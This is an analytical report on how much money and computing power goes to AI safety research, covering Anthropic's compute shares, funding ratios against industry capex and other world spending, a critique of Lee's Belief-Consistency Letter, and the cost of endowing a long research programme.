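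Safety spending can also grow quickly while its share of research stays the same. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, and by Gan's bound for that year, at least 62 percent of it went to uses other than serving paying customers. If safety's share of research was already 6 percent, it received about $0.27 billion in 2025, compared with $0.39 billion in half of 2026, so the annual rate would have nearly tripled.

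### Other companies

There is much less evidence for companies other than Anthropic. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates don't separate out safety research, so the calculation used for Anthropic can't be repeated. Gan's comparison has no breakdown for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Applying Anthropic's 6 percent to them would assume the figure that a count is meant to establish.

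The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its AI systems, Soni reported. Such reports help outsiders judge the risks, but they don't show how much the company spends on reducing them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed that month, doesn't show this either. Gan notes that it commits them to internal controls and independent auditors but doesn't set any amount of computing power for safety research.

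Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power, with safety research as one category, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would confirm that the computing power they can see is used as the company says, and they would look for computing power the company hasn't shown them. Without that search, a company could report a high safety share for the chips it declares while training its next model on undeclared ones. Lifland's main purpose is to make it possible to slow AI development, but the same reports would supply most of the data missing from the safety count.

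### The targets

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. It dissolved the team meant to use that computing power in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by mid-2023. Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If OpenAI's computing power had grown that fast from mid-2023, it would have been 64 times larger by mid-2026, and the promised fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 0.3 percent of the total.

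In the second proposal, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a target that grows with the budget. A third of the roughly $6.5 billion of computing power in the Anthropic illustration would be about $2.2 billion over six months, more than five times the estimate for safety. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic because "ethical use" covers work that its safety figure may leave out.

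*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure that uses yet another base, the company's total computing power. In this example, 64 percent goes to capability research, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to filters and other safeguards, and 4 percent to research that doesn't advance capability. Most of the rest is idle. The numbers don't describe a real company.

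| Figure | Share | Counted as safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | Safety work, without mixed work | Computing power for AI research |
| Anthropic, same week | 12% | Same | Computing power for AI-driven research |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Alignment of superintelligent AI | Computing power secured by July 2023, spread over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least 33% | Safety and ethical use | Research and development budgets |
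| Larsen and Dean's example | 4% | Research that doesn't advance capability | All computing power |

These shares have different bases, so they must be converted before they can be compared. Anthropic's 6 percent of research computing is about 4.4 percent of all its computing power, if research uses 73 percent of the total. Larsen and Dean's 4 percent of all computing power is 5.9 percent of research computing, which is very close to Anthropic's 6 percent.

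The proposal also shows how a company could meet the one-third target without a matching increase in safety work. In a second version of the example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of all computing power, customers get 51 percent and safety research gets 11 percent. Safety's share of research rises sixfold to 37 percent, mostly because capability research shrinks, while its own allocation less than triples.

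### Who gives up the computing power

A company that wants to give safety research more computing power at any one time has to take it from capability research or from customers. Gan models this choice for a single company over a period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Capability research gets 50 percent of the computing power, customers get 45 percent and safety research gets 5 percent. The total doubles every six months.

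The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, given that it hasn't happened yet, is

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of each month spent at a given level of capability, k is the danger of each step to a higher level, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger. The speed at which knowledge grows is proportional to

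½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05)

where s is safety research's share of the computing power. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing power, because the company also learns by studying the models it has already released. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The extra computing power for safety research could come from customers. Gan assumes the value customers get is proportional to the square root of their computing power, and in his main case a regulator lets them lose up to 11.5 percent of that value over the 18 months. Their share of computing power can then fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, since √(0.352 ÷ 0.45) is about 0.885. Safety research receives the difference, which raises its share to 14.8 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent.

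Doing more of the safety research early lowers the risk to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. The company starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and cuts this to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained protects against all the danger that follows, and because computing power is worth less to customers while the models are still weaker.

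Taking the computing power from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level but also adds months of exposure at each one. On balance, in the main case, each percentage point of computing power taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the period, when capability research no longer needs its half of the computing power.

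The cost of that second delay depends on whether customers can use the computing power that capability research frees. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point to safety research, starting from the 14.8 percent that customers can fund. Danger is the total hazard over the period, and cost is measured in the model's units of customer value.

| Source of the extra point | Danger removed | Cost to customers | Danger removed per unit of cost |
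|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed computing power | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can't use any of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Customers are the cheaper source if they can use all the freed computing power, and capability research is cheaper if they can't use any. The cheaper source changes when customers' share after the period ends is 63.5 percent.

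The answer can also reverse if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of the computing power. Research then becomes the better source of computing power for safety, however much customers can use, because each point taken from a larger share causes less delay. Gan compares this limit with the 73 percent in Anthropic's accounts and concludes that the company should fund extra safety by slowing capability research. The conclusion is fragile because the 73 percent includes free users and internal use. If these accounted for 10 points, research would have 63 percent, just below the limit. The 2025 bound of 62 percent was already below it.

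The result depends even more on how Gan values services. If their value rises with the fourth root of computing power, the computing power should always come from capability research, whereas a three-quarters power means always taking it from customers. Gan treats this as a choice about values and doesn't claim to have measured it. Once customers give up more than about 30 percent of their services, capability research becomes the better source even if customers could use all the computing power freed from it, because further cuts to their remaining services would hurt them too much.

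The risk figures depend on the scenario. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs the model with 25 percent, and well-timed safety work then lowers the risk to 14 percent. The main case assumes that the danger ends when the period does. When Gan lets the danger continue, the constant rule with the same 11.5 percent sacrifice leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. The model includes only one company, represents rivals by a 12-month limit on delay, and takes the growth of computing power as given. Because it measures customers' losses in an index and not in money, it can't put a monetary value on a safety budget. Its most useful result is the comparison between the two sources and the conditions that reverse it.

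The model also gives a reason to care about how companies classify mixed work. Gan has the regulator choose a fixed split before knowing how safety research works, across 13 possible cases. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capability, not knowing adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk in the main case. Where it does advance capability, the added risk reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed computing power, because the regulator chose less safety work than it could have. Anthropic's published share classifies as capability any work that serves both purposes equally, so outsiders would need a separate line for mixed work to see how much of it there is.

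## Comparing safety funding with AI investment and other world spending

A funding ratio of 1 to 400 means that the world spends $400 on something else for each dollar of safety funding. Anyone can get a dramatic ratio by choosing the two sums freely, so a fair one has to follow some rules:

1. Both sums cover the same year. External safety funding roughly triples between 2025 and 2026, so setting last year's safety budget against this year's investment makes the gap look three times wider than it is.
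2. Both sums are flows. The $924 billion of future purchases that Google had promised to make by the end of September 2026 has no place in an annual ratio.
3. The money pays for similar activities. A grant for a researcher's salary has more in common with a company's research budget than with the concrete in a data centre.
4. Both sums have a stated definition, which says what work counts, whose money counts and in which countries.

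Totals for AI investment can also include double counting. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so adding its computing bill to their construction budgets counts the same chips twice.

The ratios below measure safety funding by external commitments, which were $100 million to $220 million for 2024. For 2025 and 2026, the lower figures are the cautious estimates of $480 million and $1.3 billion. The upper figures, $566 million and $1.85 billion, are the sums of the rows in the November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 2026 sum is slightly higher than in August because a new $100 million entry for Astralis and higher figures for several smaller funds outweighed a drop in the Longview estimate from $350 million to $200 million.

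### Company investment

AI safety funding is usually compared with the capital expenditure (capex) of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which build most of the world's large data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined forecast for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, after they spent $515 billion in the first nine months. The Financial Times put the 2025 total at $410 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024.

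These sums are 1,100–2,500 times external safety funding for 2024, 720–850 times for 2025 and 390–570 times for 2026. The ratio fell even though the companies nearly tripled their capex in two years, because safety funding grew faster. By Manifund's totals, safety funding more than triples in 2026, while capex rises by 78 percent.

Decisions by two funders produced most of that growth. Coefficient Giving accounts for 46 percent of the increase in Manifund's totals, and the OpenAI Foundation for 19 percent. Some of the rest reflects missing data, because Manifund's list has no 2025 figure for Astralis, a foundation that raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If Coefficient had kept its giving at the 2025 level, the 2026 ratio on Manifund's figures would be about 1 to 580 instead of 1 to 390.

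The AI investment figures are also more certain than the safety figures. The companies had already spent about 70 percent of their forecast by the end of September, whereas much of the safety money was still a plan or a multi-year commitment. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, according to Manifund, so some of it may go to biosecurity. Replacing Coefficient's commitments with the earlier estimate of what its grantees spend each year widens the ratios to about 1 to 980 for 2025 and 1 to 480 for 2026. The gap still halves from 2025 to 2026, so the narrowing doesn't depend on counting commitments as spending.

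In dollars, however, the gap grew. Capex exceeded safety funding by about $410 billion in 2025 and will exceed it by nearly $730 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. Safety funders would then have to commit $1.8 billion to $2.6 billion to keep the ratio the same.

Errors in the capex figures matter little compared with the 40 percent uncertainty in the safety total. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of spending by the four companies in the third quarter, while the Financial Times counts $207 billion, as relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Most of this 1 or 2 percent difference is at Amazon, where Fitzgerald includes finance leases.

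The choice of companies affects the ratio more. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, planned to invest $88 billion in 2026. Adding that sum would widen the ratio by about an eighth, though some of the money surely goes to rockets and satellites. The broadest measure is worldwide AI capex, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at close to $1 trillion a year, giving a ratio of 1 to 540–770.

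### Why capex is a poor match for research

Much of the capital spending has nothing to do with making AI more powerful. Of the $79 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter, $51 billion went to its cloud division and $28 billion went to the rest of the company, including warehouses and deliveries. Even the cloud division's new servers may be used for other things, such as running a bank's website.

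Most of the chips that do run AI are used by someone other than the leading developers. Epoch estimates this by converting all AI chips into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Installation takes a few months, so data centres were running perhaps 12 million to 16 million. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these, Anthropic probably more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch estimates that the three companies together used 20 to 30 percent of the world total.

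Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their frontier laboratories may use only half of that share. Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see. With these two laboratories included, the five leading developers use about 35 to 45 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch calls its estimates tentative. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry, so their share in late 2026 is probably larger.

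These developers also use much of their computing power to serve customers. If research takes half to three quarters of it, as estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 suggest, then frontier research used roughly a sixth to a third of the world's AI computing power. A ratio based on all AI capex therefore makes the gap between spending on safety and on frontier research look three to six times larger than it is.

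Timing distorts the ratio as well. A grant pays for a year or two of work, but a server lasts about six years. Google told investors that servers and networking equipment made up 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter, and data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years, the other 35 percent. Suppose that all four companies have the same mix, and that data centres last 20 years. Spreading the cost of everything they have bought since the start of 2024 over its useful life, with half a year's use for purchases made in 2026, gives

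0.65 × $1,025 billion ÷ 6 + 0.35 × $1,025 billion ÷ 20 ≈ $129 billion

for 2026. The $1,025 billion is the capex of 2024 and 2025 plus half that of 2026. On this basis the ratio would be only 1 to 70–100, though equipment from before 2024 would raise it somewhat. Capex exceeds the yearly cost of the equipment in use whenever investment is growing, and here it has been growing by 60 to 80 percent a year.

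Capex measures how much the industry is betting on AI and how fast the computing power behind future models is growing. Judging whether safety researchers are keeping up with the people building those models requires a different denominator.

### Research against research

The best available figures for research spending come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch reports that OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing power in 2025 and that its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Counting half of the 2025 amount as research gives $8 billion. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing that year, of which an estimated 60 percent, or $4.4 billion, went to research. Together, the two companies spent about $12.4 billion on computing for research, or $22–26 for every dollar of external safety funding.

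For 2026, half of OpenAI's $50 billion is $25 billion. Anthropic's prospectus allows a more precise estimate of its share. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) starts from the company's $8.95 billion in computing spending in the first half of the year. Subtracting $2.38 billion for paying customers and at most $640 million for free users leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Doubling this gives about $11.9 billion for the year. The two companies' combined total is about $37 billion, which gives a ratio of 1 to 20–28.

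This ratio hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, because research budgets at the two companies tripled, about as fast as safety funding grew. The capex ratio fell by a third to a half, because safety funding grew faster than capital spending. Safety funding probably didn't grow faster than research spending at frontier AI developers overall.

Two of the inputs are weak. The $11.9 billion is too high in one respect, because it includes Anthropic's internal use of its models for work other than research. It is too low in another, because it doubles first-half spending even though the company's computing bill was rising steeply through the year. OpenAI may have changed its research share since 2025. If research took 40 percent of the $50 billion, the 2026 ratio would be 1 to 17–25, and at 60 percent it would be 1 to 23–32. None of these ratios shows the large improvement seen in the capex ratio.

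The calculation leaves out salaries and three other large developers. Based on Epoch's figures for each developer's share of computing power, the leading five used about 2.3 times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the other three paid similar prices and used a similar proportion of their computing power for research, the five together spent about $29 billion on research computing in 2025, or 50 to 60 times safety funding.

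The safety side is also incomplete because it includes only outside money. Anthropic's one-week figure of 6 percent for safety is a ratio of about 1 to 16 inside the company. A full comparison would compare all safety work, both outside and inside the companies, with all capability research, but we would need the other developers' safety shares to make it.

### Where the published ratios come from

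People who write about safety funding have published ratios anywhere from 1 to 100 to 1 to 10,000. It is tempting to treat the spread as a disagreement about facts, but most of it comes from definitions. The figures for a single year, 2025, are enough to produce nearly the whole range:

- OpenAI's and Anthropic's research computing, divided by everything on Manifund's list: 1 to 22.
- The five leading developers' research computing, divided by what Coefficient's grantees are likely to have spent that year: 1 to 110.
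- The four companies' capex, divided by the cautious total of safety commitments: 1 to 850.
- The same capex, divided by foundational research alone, if that received a tenth of the cautious total: 1 to 8,500.

The last figure is nearly 400 times the first, even though the underlying spending is the same. A writer can alarm readers with the fourth definition or reassure them with the first, and either choice is defensible if the writer states it. The common mistake is to take the numerator from one definition and the conclusion from another, for example by quoting 1 to 8,500 as evidence that companies neglect safety, when that ratio excludes all company spending on safety.

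In the notes to *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee puts the ratio of alignment to capability spending at 1:1,000. Lee estimates $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion for alignment and $200 billion to more than $600 billion for capabilities, which gives a range of 1:1,000 to 1:6,000. The capability estimates far exceed what the leading developers spend on research and are closer to estimates of all investment in AI.

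Lee argues that the ratio matters because, if safety and capability research are in a race, doubling safety funding should help about as much as halving capability funding, or at worst quadrupling safety funding should. To show how lopsided the race is, Lee imagines adding $1 billion to each side. With the letter's figures, alignment funding becomes six to 11 times as large, while capability spending rises by at most half a percent. With the 2026 figures, the same addition raises safety funding by only 54 to 77 percent, though that is still far more than the 0.14 percent rise in capex.

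### World output, armies and foreign aid

The global comparisons use 2024 because all the totals for that year are reasonably firm. World output was about $111 trillion by the World Bank's measure. External safety funding was between 0.00009 and 0.0002 percent of that, or between one dollar in 1.1 million and one in 500,000.

If world output in 2026 is roughly $120 trillion, safety funding is 0.0011 to 0.0015 percent of it, about a hundred times the share that Critch found in 2017. His lower benchmark of 0.1 percent would now be $120 billion a year, so funding would still have to grow 65- to 92-fold to reach it. World output is a useful fixed yardstick for tracking safety funding over the years, but it is a poor guide to whether the level is right, because nearly every research field gets a tiny share of it.

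Military budgets are a more natural comparison, since they too exist partly to prevent disasters. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at $2,718 billion in 2024, which is 12,000 to 27,000 times AI safety funding. It put US spending at $997 billion, compared with the $820 billion that Lee takes from USAFacts, a website that compiles government data. The two sources define military spending differently, which changes any ratio based on US spending by about a fifth.

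Militaries also do many things besides preventing catastrophe, such as guarding trade routes, helping allies, providing jobs and fighting wars that their governments chose. Their budgets cover fuel, pensions and ships, while safety funding pays mostly for research and the people who do it, so military research and development would be a closer match than the whole budget. Military spending still shows that governments can find very large sums for security when they regard a threat as their responsibility.

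The members of the OECD's aid committee, which include most of the world's rich donor countries, gave $212 billion in foreign aid in 2024, or 960 to 2,100 times safety funding. Aid is a better comparison than military spending in one respect, because it is given to benefit others. But most of it buys things whose effects donors can count, such as vaccines, food and shelter for refugees. The ratio can't show that moving a dollar from vaccines to alignment would do more good.

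All these ratios are narrower now, because safety funding in 2026 is at least six times what it was in 2024, while military budgets and aid have changed far less. Comparing 2026 safety funding with 2024 spending gives ratios of about 1 to 1,500–2,100 for world military spending and 1 to 110–160 for aid. These are only rough, since they break the rule of comparing figures from the same year. The aid ratio is probably too wide, because the OECD expected aid to fall by 9 to 17 percent in 2025.

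### Climate, nuclear and pandemic risk

Spending on other global risks seems to be the fairest comparison, but the result depends heavily on what counts as spending on a risk. Climate Policy Initiative, a research organization that tracks climate finance, estimates that the world invested about $2 trillion in 2024 in cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. That is 9,000 to 20,000 times external safety funding. However, much of it went into solar farms, power grids and electric cars that investors and drivers bought for profit or their own use.

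Climate philanthropy is a better comparison for AI safety funding. ClimateWorks, a foundation that studies climate giving, estimated that donors gave $9 billion to $16 billion in 2023 to limit climate change. That was about 120 to 210 times the roughly $77 million that the three largest AI safety funders gave that year. Excluding commercial investment and nearly all government money shrinks the gap by a factor of about 100. Safety funding in 2026 would be roughly a tenth of the 2023 climate figure.

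Whether AI safety receives more or less money than nuclear risk depends on what counts as spending on nuclear risk. The nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which is 450 to 1,000 times AI safety funding. But that money maintains and modernizes the weapons, and people disagree about whether this lowers the danger through deterrence or raises it. Philanthropy that aims to prevent nuclear war came to about $50 million a year around 2020, when Ord put AI safety spending at $10 million to $50 million. The MacArthur Foundation, the largest nuclear funder, has since withdrawn, and AI safety almost certainly receives many times as much private money as nuclear risk today.

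In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding to prepare for pandemics. This is an estimate of need, so a fair comparison would use an estimate of what AI safety needs, not actual safety spending, as people sometimes do. Much preparedness spending is also part of ordinary health budgets, because a laboratory that tests for measles can test for a new virus.

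Coefficient's spending on AI safety and biosecurity allows a cleaner comparison, because the same people allocate both budgets in the same year. In 2025 it committed more than five dollars to AI safety for each dollar to biosecurity. The split reflects one funder's judgement of what its next dollar would achieve, which comparisons with national budgets don't. The split doesn't show that the world as a whole neglects pandemics more than AI, because governments provide most of the money for pandemic preparedness.

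### Ice cream, dung flies and lipstick

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord wrote that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on making sure that the technologies it develops don't destroy it. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In his notes, he put spending aimed at reducing such risks at around $100 million a year, about 1/600 of the ice cream market, which was worth about $60 billion in 2018.

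Ord's claim covers every existential risk, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, though people often repeat it as if it were only about AI. It still holds despite the growth in funding. External AI safety funding alone is $1.3 billion to $1.85 billion in 2026, and ice cream spending, even at its 2018 level of $60 billion, is 32 to 46 times as much. The comparison would fail if protecting the future were defined broadly enough to include a fraction of military or public health spending, because the total would then pass $60 billion. This is why Ord counted only spending specifically aimed at protecting the future.

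He also pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. It is fair to criticise how little this small treaty office receives, but its budget doesn't include what countries spend on defence against biological attack.

Nick Bostrom's version compares scholarly attention, not money, so it can't support claims about budgets. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he observed that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. A chart in his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes a similar point by comparing the number of academic papers on human extinction with the numbers on dung beetles, Star Trek and other subjects. Counts like these depend on search terms. A search for "extinction" can miss papers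 on reactor or virus safety that bear on human survival, while a search for "dung beetle" finds almost every paper on dung beetles.

Lipstick is the weakest of the three comparisons. Market researchers put worldwide sales at roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year, depending partly on whether they include gloss and balm. That is still 5 to 15 times external AI safety funding in 2026. But if companies' own safety work is several times what Anthropic's figures suggest for that company alone, total safety spending could reach the low end of the sales range. The world may already spend more on AI safety than on lipstick advertising.

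These comparisons make a sum like $1 billion easier to picture, and they show that the world can afford to spend more on safety research. They don't show that it should, because the amount people spend on ice cream, for example, has no bearing on how much useful safety research there is to fund.

### Testing the Belief-Consistency Letter

Lee tries to draw a conclusion about value from a funding ratio. In the letter, Lee demands that governments be consistent and argues that if they spend 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on the military, they must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than military risk.

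The argument has three more steps. First, Lee assumes that military risk to a powerful country is equivalent to less than an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing by 8,000 leaves a 0.001 percent chance of such a catastrophe from AI. Second, the letter cites much higher estimates. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 2.1 percent in a forecasting tournament published in 2023, the public 5 percent and AI experts 12 percent. Third, Lee works out how sure a government would have to be that all these people are wrong. If it admits even a 0.05 percent chance of finding on further study that the risk is 2 percent, its own estimate can't be below

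0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 0.001 percent.

So a government that is content with its budget must be 99.95 percent certain that it won't come round to the experts' view.

The arithmetic is right, but Lee gives no source for the 8 percent. The lower expert figure of 5 percent comes from a separate 2022 survey about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, not the death of one person in ten. If the military budget stays at $820 billion, the ratio changes to 1 to 440–630 in 2026, which raises the implied risk from AI to 0.013–0.018 percent and lowers the required certainty to between 99.1 and 99.4 percent. On Lee's reasoning, that level of certainty would still be hard to defend.

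The main difficulty is in the first step, because governments should set budgets by what the next dollar would achieve, not by the size of each risk. A smaller risk that can be reduced cheaply may deserve more funding than a large one that money can't reduce. One reader of the letter called the opening inference a non sequitur for this reason, and Lee replied with a footnote stating the missing assumption that spending 10 percent more would cut both risks by a similar percentage.

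A little algebra shows what the footnote does. Let x be the spending on a risk, p the probability of catastrophe, and e the percentage by which p falls when x rises by 1 percent. One more dollar then lowers the probability by e × p ÷ x. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, a government gains by moving money between them until the next dollar achieves the same on both sides. That happens when

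military budget ÷ AI budget = (e for military risk ÷ e for AI risk) × (military risk ÷ AI risk)

If the values of e are equal, the first fraction on the right is 1, and budgets should be proportional to risks. Lee's inference is therefore valid if the footnote is true.

But Lee's assumption about equal percentages is a strong one when the budgets are so different. One percent of $800 billion is $8 billion, and one percent of $0.1 billion is $1 million, so Lee is assuming that $1 million reduces AI risk by the same proportion as $8 billion reduces military risk. If a dollar instead removed the same absolute amount of risk in either field, moving money from one to the other would gain nothing, however different the risks or the budgets were. The conclusion that governments are inconsistent therefore depends on the assumption about returns and doesn't follow from the 8,000-fold ratio alone.

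A military risk of 8 percent is about 4 times the superforecasters' 2 percent for AI. An 8,000-fold budget gap would therefore be justified only if a given percentage increase in spending worked 2,000 times better on military risk than on AI risk. For the 2026 budget ratio, it would have to work 110 to 160 times better.

Lee's reply is the best part of the case. Nobody knows how well safety money works, so the hopeful possibility accounts for most of the expected benefit. If there is a 50 percent chance that spending 10 percent more cuts AI risk by 10 percent, the expected cut is at least 5 percent. By the same reasoning, a government that sees more than about a 1 percent chance of equal returns can't believe that returns are 110 times worse on average, so it should want to spend more than the world does now. This supports an increase, but not spending as much as on the military, because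 returns will fall as the budget grows and the ratio doesn't show how fast.

Readers made two other objections. One was that budgets result from political bargaining. Military spending preserves the status quo and rewards voters in many districts, so a legislature can approve an 8,000-fold gap in spending even if no member believes the risks differ that much. Lee conceded the point about political motives. The letter's argument therefore fails as a description of what governments must believe, though a single adviser could still use it to decide which budget to increase.

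The other objection was that there must be something to spend the money on. Lee asked critics to imagine an army whose enemies have built swarms of drones that destroy its tanks cheaply, with no known defence, and argued that it wouldn't cut its budget. A critic replied that "concrete plans translate into a budget", and that the army in the example has no solution. Lee suggested a few uses for the money, such as protecting AI companies' networks, testing expensive alignment ideas, university grants and a reserve for an emergency shutdown, and admitted that somebody else could probably plan it better. The drone example justifies paying people to look for a defence, but an army can do that with a small part of its budget. The search alone doesn't justify spending on the scale of what the lost tanks cost.

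### The ratios side by side

Each ratio is the number of dollars of other spending for every dollar of external safety funding. The ratios are ranges mainly because the safety total is uncertain.

| Other spending | Year | Amount | Ratio: 1 to | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of four technology companies | 2024 | $250 billion | 1,100–2,500 | Buys long-lived assets, mostly for uses other than frontier research |
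| Same | 2025 | $410 billion | 720–850 | Same |
| Same | 2026 | $720–740 billion | 390–570 | Same, and partly forecasts |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025 | $12.4 billion | 22–26 | Leaves out salaries and other developers |
| Same | 2026 | $37 billion | 20–28 | Same, and partly forecasts |
| Research computing at five developers | 2025 | $29 billion | 50–60 | Scaled up from two companies |
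| World output | 2024 | $111 trillion | 500,000–1.1 million | Includes everything people produce |
| World military spending | 2024 | $2.7 trillion | 12,000–27,000 | Has many purposes besides preventing catastrophe |
| US military spending (Lee's source) | 2024 | $820 billion | 3,700–8,200 | One country against worldwide safety funding |
| Foreign aid | 2024 | $212 billion | 960–2,100 | Pays mostly for goods and services |
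| Climate investment | 2024 | $2 trillion | 9,000–20,000 | Much of it earns a return |
| Climate philanthropy | 2023 | $9–16 billion | 120–210 | Safety side has only the three largest funders |
| Nuclear arsenals | 2024 | $100 billion | 450–1,000 | May raise the risk |
| Nuclear-risk philanthropy | About 2020 | $50 million | 1–5 | Leaves out governments |
| Coefficient's biosecurity grants | 2025 | $65 million | 0.2 | One funder on both sides |
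| Ice cream | About 2018 | $60 billion | 600 | Safety side covers all existential risks |

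## What decades of foundational research would cost

The price of a long research programme depends on the number of researchers, the full cost of each one, the computing power they use, the number of years, and the return that the money earns before anyone spends it. The yearly cost is

A = N × (c + k)

where N is the number of researchers, c is the full cost of each (pay, support staff, rent and so on) and k is each one's yearly computing bill. A donor who wants to pay for the whole programme at once needs less than A times the number of years, because the unspent money earns a return. If that return is r a year after inflation and the bills fall due at the end of each of T years, the sum needed today (the present value) is

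PV = A × [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] ÷ r

A permanent endowment pays out only its return and leaves the capital alone. T is then infinite, the square bracket becomes 1, and the formula shrinks to

endowment = A ÷ r

Employing 1,000 researchers at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year, with nothing extra for computing. At a 3 percent real return, funding them for thirty years would take about $5.9 billion today ($300 million × 19.6), compared with $9 billion if the money earned nothing. A permanent endowment would take $10 billion, only $4.1 billion more than thirty years of funding.

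The four big technology companies plan to spend about $725 billion on capex in 2026, or $2 billion a day, so the thirty-year fund equals about three days of their spending. That compares a lump sum meant to last thirty years with a rate of spending. On an annual basis, the programme's $300 million equals about three and a half hours of capex. It is also 16 to 23 percent of what outside funders expect to commit to AI safety in 2026, so existing donors could already afford a programme of this size.

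With an assumed return of 5 percent, the thirty-year fund falls to $4.6 billion and the endowment to $6 billion. At 1 percent, they rise to $7.7 billion and $30 billion.

### What a researcher really costs

The figure of $300,000 is within reason. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, which comes to $300,000 over a 2,000-hour year. But an institute also employs managers, accountants and event organizers, so its accounts give a better idea of the full cost.

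Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives the clearest figures. Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, work that depends more on people than on computing power. Its 2026 budget is $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for 16.02 if it raises more money. Both budgets average about $318,000 per full-time position, including staff who aren't researchers. If two thirds of the staff are researchers (an assumption, since the budget doesn't give a breakdown), the total cost per researcher is about $475,000.

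MIRI (2025) gives no total headcount but splits its budget by function. Of roughly $8 million for 2026, $2.3 million goes to research, nearly all of it for pay, and $2.6 million goes to operations. Dividing operations spending between research and outreach in proportion to their pay brings the full cost of research to about $3.6 million, or $1.73 for each dollar of researchers' pay. At that ratio, a researcher who costs $250,000 to employ would cost about $430,000 including overhead.

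Tax filings support a similar estimate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The technical staff named in the filing typically earned about $225,000, including pay some received from a related organization. Since pay is about half of METR's spending, doubling that figure gives a cost of about $450,000 per technical employee. This is a crude estimate because METR's other spending may include experiments as well as overheads, and because doubling leaves out part of the cost of support staff.

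Three rough methods give estimates between $430,000 and $475,000, so $450,000 is a fairer assumption than $300,000 for people who mostly think, write and run small tests. Using $450,000 raises the thirty-year fund to $8.8 billion and the endowment to $15 billion.

Some organizations' accounts are too erratic to help estimate future costs. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* shows that Redwood Research spent $12.6 million in 2023 and $2.9 million in 2024, with only about a quarter of each year's spending going to pay. Coefficient's recent two-year grant to Redwood provides about twelve times as much per year as Redwood spent in 2024, so the cost of a Redwood researcher in 2026 could not have been predicted from the cost in 2024.

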